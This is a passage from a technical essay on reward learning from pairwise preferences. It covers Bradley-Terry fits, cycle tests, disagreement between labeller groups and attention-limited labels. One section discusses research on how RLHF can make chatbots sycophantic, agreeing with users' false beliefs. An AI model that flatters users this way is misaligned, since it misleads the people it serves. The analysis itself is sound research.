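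With unlimited labels, the ordering that agrees with the most labels is the correct one, provided that the better response in every pair wins more than half the time. Sun and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a learned ordering that agrees with nearly all of the labels, but it is too weak to be much use in practice. For example, if the ordering matches 99.75% of the labels, the theorem guarantees 80% agreement with the true order at best. Models usually can't match that many labels. If the rewards of the responses have a standard deviation of 1, BTL labellers pick the better of two random responses less than three quarters of the time, and no model can agree with their labels more often than that on average.

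Rewards in the right order can still lead to the wrong policy when outcomes depend on chance, as the gamble between a and c shows, or when training penalizes drift from the starting model. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give three responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1, the best policy gives them with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Squaring the rewards to 4, 1 and 0 preserves their order but changes the probabilities to 94%, 5% and 2%. Adjusting β can bring the first response back to 67%, but the other two then get 20% and 13%.

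Getting the order of individual rewards right is also not enough when a return is the sum of several rewards. If one episode has step rewards of 3 and 0, and another has 2 and 2, the second has the higher return, 4 to 3. Squaring each step reward keeps the individual steps in the right order, but the first episode then has the higher return, 9 to 8. A developer who wants to add up step rewards therefore needs to know their relative sizes, even if nothing in the task is random.

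## Labels that no single reward explains

A wrong link function distorts the inferred gaps in return, but one true reward still explains the labels. Some sets of labels can't be explained by any single reward, because the labellers disagree with each other or notice some differences more easily than others. A BTL fit still gives every episode a score, so it matters what the scores mean in that case.

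### The cycle test

Under the BTL model, log-odds add along a chain of comparisons, so they sum to zero around any cycle (a chain that returns to its starting point). Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves the converse for any connected set of comparisons in which no probability is 0 or 1. If the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle, some set of scores reproduces every choice probability, and these scores are unique up to an added constant.

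Two groups of labellers can each follow the BTL rule exactly and still produce pooled labels that break it. Suppose a thermostat keeps the room comfortable for four steps in τ1. In τ2 it does so for only two steps but uses less energy. In τ3 it overheats the room and wastes energy. Half the labellers care about comfort and give the three episodes returns of 4, 2 and 0. The other half care about energy and give them returns of 0, 1 and 0.

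| Comparison | Comfort group | Energy group | Pooled | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ1 over τ2 | 88% | 27% | 57.5% | 0.30 |
| τ2 over τ3 | 88% | 73% | 80.6% | 1.42 |
| τ1 over τ3 | 98% | 50% | 74.1% | 1.05 |

The first two log-odds add up to 1.73, so τ1 should beat τ3 85% of the time. The pooled figure is 74% because pooling averages the probabilities, which generally gives a different result from averaging the log-odds.

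With two groups of labellers of equal size, the majority prefers the episode with the higher average return, because σ(x) + σ(y) exceeds 1 exactly when x + y is positive. With unequal groups, majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose 60% of labellers give episodes τ1, τ2 and τ3 returns of 2, 1 and 0, and the other 40% give them 0, 5 and 10. Then τ2 beats τ1 56% of the time, τ3 beats τ2 56% of the time, and τ1 beats τ3 53% of the time.

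### What the fit converges to

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the choice probabilities in the data, without assuming that any reward produced them. Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that item i beats item j, let qᵢⱼ = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) be the fitted probability, and let ρᵢⱼ be the share of all comparisons that involve this pair. They prove that minimising the BTL loss with unlimited data is the same as minimising

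Σ ρᵢⱼ [pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ) + (1 − pᵢⱼ) ln((1 − pᵢⱼ)/(1 − qᵢⱼ))].

The bracket is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities agree and positive otherwise. If some reward reproduces all the probabilities, the fit converges to them. If none does, the fit converges to the closest BTL probabilities, where the pairs compared most often have the most weight.

The choice of pairs can therefore change the ranking. Here are the fits to the pooled thermostat labels, with τ3 fixed at 0.

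| Share of comparisons: τ1–τ2, τ1–τ3, τ2–τ3 | Score of τ1 | Score of τ2 |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 1.37 | 1.10 |
| One third each | 1.29 | 1.17 |
| 10%, 45%, 45% | 1.17 | 1.28 |

The labellers and their preferences are the same in every row, and the data are unlimited. In the last row, τ2 comes first because most comparisons involve τ3, and τ2 does better against it.

At the best fit, the slope of the loss is zero, which means that each episode wins as often under the model as it does in the data:

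Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ for every i.

So for a given schedule of comparisons, the fit depends only on each episode's total number of wins. Changing the labels without changing these totals doesn't affect the fit. For example, we could flip three results so that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and the fit would be the same.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this by adding such cycles to BTL preferences among 16 items. With 131,072 comparisons, the typical error in the scores was 0.10 for the original preferences and 0.07 for the altered ones, so both fits were approaching the same scores. But the typical error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the altered ones. A developer who only checked whether the scores had settled would miss this larger error.

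The fitted scores can also mislead about risk. Averaged over the two groups, the returns of τ1, τ2 and τ3 are 2, 1.5 and 0, so a gamble between τ1 and τ3 is better on average than getting τ2 for certain if the chance of τ1 is above 75%. With equal sampling, the threshold calculated from the fitted scores is 90%.

### When the ranking is right

If every pair appears equally often and each item has its own score, the fit ranks the items by their average win rate. This is because the fit matches each item's expected wins to its observed wins, and an item with a higher score has more expected wins. The ranking agrees with the majority if the item that wins more often in each pair also does at least as well as the other against every third item. The thermostat labels don't meet this condition, since τ1 beats τ2 but does worse than τ2 against τ3.

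Pukdee and colleagues also prove a guarantee for finite data, but it assumes that the labels do follow a BTL model. It depends on two quantities. One is the margin, the true gap in reward between two responses. The other is the connectivity λ, which measures how well the comparisons test the differences that matter later. To calculate it, take two candidate reward functions and divide their average squared disagreement on the compared pairs by the variance of their difference over the responses of interest. λ is the lowest value of this ratio for any two candidates. The share of pairs in the right order is then, with high probability, at least

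(share of pairs with a gap of k or more) − C/(k²λ), for any k above 0,

where C shrinks as the data grow. Wide gaps tolerate larger errors, and high connectivity makes the errors smaller.

To see whether this helps explain real results, they trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions.

| Training data | Learned gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
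|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP beat the first two datasets despite its smaller gaps. This fits the theory, because the first two concentrate on safety and cover the test questions less well. But the experiment used only four datasets, and one of them has the same source as the test. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well a fitted reward ranks responses when people's preferences form cycles.

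### Differences that labellers miss

Labels can fail the cycle test even if everyone would agree after careful thought. In Xing's model, the log-odds for a pair are

ηᵢⱼ + βᵢⱼ(Rᵢ − Rⱼ),

where R is the reward the labeller would assign after considering everything relevant. The attention β measures how much of the difference gets through, and the default η covers habits such as picking the first option. If β is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, this is the BTL model with rescaled rewards. If β varies, the log-odds generally fail the test.

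Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. C's flaw is obvious next to B but hard to notice next to A, so A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. Every majority is right. With equal sampling, the fit nevertheless gives B a score of 1.11 and A only 0.98, because B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%. (The numbers come from an example of Xing's, at one particular scale.)

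An analyst who suspects this can't correct for it using the choices alone. If one response beats another 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1. The gap in reward could be 1 with an attention of 1, or 10 with an attention of 0.1. The winner could also be worse by 1, with an attention of 1 and a default of 2 in its favour. Xing proves that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces all the choice frequencies exactly. If the analyst assumes there are no defaults, any rewards that rank the majority's choice higher in every pair will fit, given suitable levels of attention. More labels or a larger reward model would not help, but measurements other than the choices, such as response times, might.

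Low attention also makes each label less informative. The number of labels needed to find out which of two responses is better grows as 1/β², so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many labels.

Labels can pass the cycle test even when the scores are not the rewards people would endorse. If labellers have a fixed preference for concise responses, that preference adds the same amount to a concise response's score in every comparison, so the log-odds around a cycle still sum to zero. The raters who mistook a gripper in front of the camera for a successful grasp could also have passed the test.

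### Four responses to a false belief

A chatbot is sycophantic if it agrees with a user's false belief instead of correcting it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study when preference labels lead to a reward that favours agreement. They measure the labellers' bias as the average log-odds that labellers prefer the agreeing response, over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response. If the preferences follow a BTL model, this average is positive exactly when agreeing responses have the higher average reward.

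Without that assumption, the two can have opposite signs. In the counterexample, responses a and b agree with the user, while c and d correct the mistake.

| Pair | Share of mixed comparisons | Agreeing response wins | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and c | 12.5% | 41.4% | −0.35 |
| a and d | 4.2% | 12.6% | −1.94 |
| b and c | 62.5% | 35.6% | −0.59 |
| b and d | 20.8% | 98.0% | 3.89 |

The average log-odds are +0.32, which suggests a bias towards agreement. But the BTL fit gives the agreeing responses an average reward 0.07 lower than the correcting ones. Training on this reward with a strong penalty for drift would make the model slightly less sycophantic.

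The average log-odds is positive only because b wins 98% of its comparisons against d. If we average win rates instead, the agreeing responses win only 48% of the mixed comparisons, and the fit reproduces this figure exactly because it matches total wins. So the fitted reward is consistent with the average win rate but not with the average log-odds.

Shapira and colleagues also prove that the signs agree when the bias is large enough compared with the fit's average error on mixed pairs. This condition is hard to meet when some probabilities are extreme. In this example, the average log-odds would have to exceed about 8.8.

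### Recovering the groups

If the trouble comes from pooling, an analyst could try to recover each group's rewards from the pooled frequencies, but three episodes are too few. With two groups, they give three frequencies for five unknowns, which are two reward gaps per group and the groups' relative size. In general, n episodes give n(n − 1)/2 frequencies for 2n − 1 unknowns, so four episodes give six frequencies for seven unknowns, and five give ten for nine.

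*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that with two BTL groups and at least five items, knowing exactly how often each item beats each other item is enough to determine both sets of scores and the size of each group, though not which group comes first. There are exceptions, such as two groups with identical scores, but they have measure zero, so scores drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never produce one. The paper also proves a similar result for groups with known shares of 70% and 30%, and according to the paper, the same procedure can check other shares. It leaves mixtures of three or more groups open.

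The theorem gives neither the number of labels an analyst would need nor an efficient way to compute the answer. Small errors in the frequencies could matter a lot. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier methods had more information, such as several comparisons known to come from the same person or type of person. Developers can use this information too if they record who gave each answer.

### From responses to episodes

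Most of this work concerns single responses, although Xing lists trajectories among the things people compare. The cycle test, the thermostat example and the limits on separating reward from attention involve only choice probabilities for pairs, so they apply unchanged to episodes. The cycle test needs several answers about each pair, as does Makur and Singh's test of the link function.

If an episode's score is a sum of step rewards that depend only on the temperature and the time, changing one step must change the score by the same amount whatever happens in the other steps. Suppose a labeller cares only whether the room was cold twice in a row, which lowers an episode's score by 2. The log-odds still pass the cycle test, because every two-step episode has a score. But the labeller prefers "warm, warm" to "warm, cold" 50% of the time, and "cold, warm" to "cold, cold" 88% of the time. Both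 pairs differ only in whether the second step is warm or cold, so a sum of step rewards would make the two percentages equal.

The convergence theorem of Pukdee and colleagues covers any family of score functions, including sums of step rewards. With a table of step rewards, the fit matches how often each kind of step occurs in the winning episodes, rather than how often each episode wins. If labellers disagree about one kind of step, the error can spread to the rewards of steps that often occur with it.

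Another of their results becomes more useful for episodes. They prove that the BTL model holds exactly whenever the winner and the loser come independently from two separate sources, with a score equal to the logarithm of

(probability of the item among winners)/(probability of the item among losers).

Suppose all the winning episodes come from a better policy and all the losing ones from a worse policy, with both starting from the same state in the same environment. The transition probabilities cancel from the ratio of an episode's probabilities under the two policies, so its score is a sum of step rewards. Each step reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities. If the better policy turns the heater on in a cold room 90% of the time and the worse one does so 30% of the time, the reward for turning it on is ln 3 ≈ 1.1. The BTL model fits these labels perfectly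 even though nobody has judged any episodes, and the rewards describe only how the two policies differ.

Pukdee and colleagues suggest checking for this independence as a diagnostic, and warn that the model may fail when, for example, someone writes the winner by editing the loser. But the check can wrongly reject a correct model. If a BTL labeller compares randomly chosen items with different rewards, the winners and losers are generally not independent.

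The theorem on mixtures applies to any five episodes whose returns can vary independently. It recovers each group's returns but not the rewards for individual steps, which remain ambiguous in the same ways as for a single labeller, including potential shaping.

### One score or several

The case for a single reward is partly practical, because a developer usually has to release one policy for everyone and a single score may describe the pooled preferences well enough. In votes on pairs of chatbots from a public leaderboard, Xing found cycles that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.008). But after allowing for chance, the best single set of scores lost only about 0.0013 bits per vote, compared with the 1 bit carried by an evenly split vote. The data combine votes across many prompts and people, so they could hide much larger disagreements about particular prompts. They also don't establish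 whether limited attention or pooling caused the cycles.

A fitted score can be a legitimate summary even if no reward produced the labels, provided that its definition does not depend on which pairs people compared. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) defines such scores as those whose differences are closest to the log-odds, weighting every pair equally. For the thermostat labels, this gives 1.28 for τ1 and 1.20 for τ2, however unevenly the comparisons were distributed, as long as each pair has enough of them.

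But other summaries are equally legitimate, and they can disagree. Frauen and colleagues also consider the average win rate, known as the Borda score, and rank centrality, which is the share of time a rater would spend on each item if they kept switching to items that beat the current one. In Xing's example with A, B and C, the Borda score ranks B first, while rank centrality ranks A first, with 39% of the time against 35% for B. The data don't determine which summary is right, so the developer has to choose one according to its purpose.

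Modelling the labellers takes more work but keeps information that a single score discards. A developer cannot tell from the pooled score for τ2 that one group prefers τ1 and the other does not. A developer who knew this could train a different policy for each group or look for an episode that both groups like. The pooled thermostat scores are also a poor guide to what people value, since they match neither group's returns.

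Separating the groups doesn't settle how to combine them, because each group's returns are in units of its own noise. Adding the returns gives more weight to the group that answers more consistently. If the energy group valued the episodes as before but had half the noise, its fitted returns would be 0, 2 and 0 instead of 0, 1 and 0. The two groups' returns would then sum to 4 for both τ1 and τ2, so these episodes would tie in the pooled vote.
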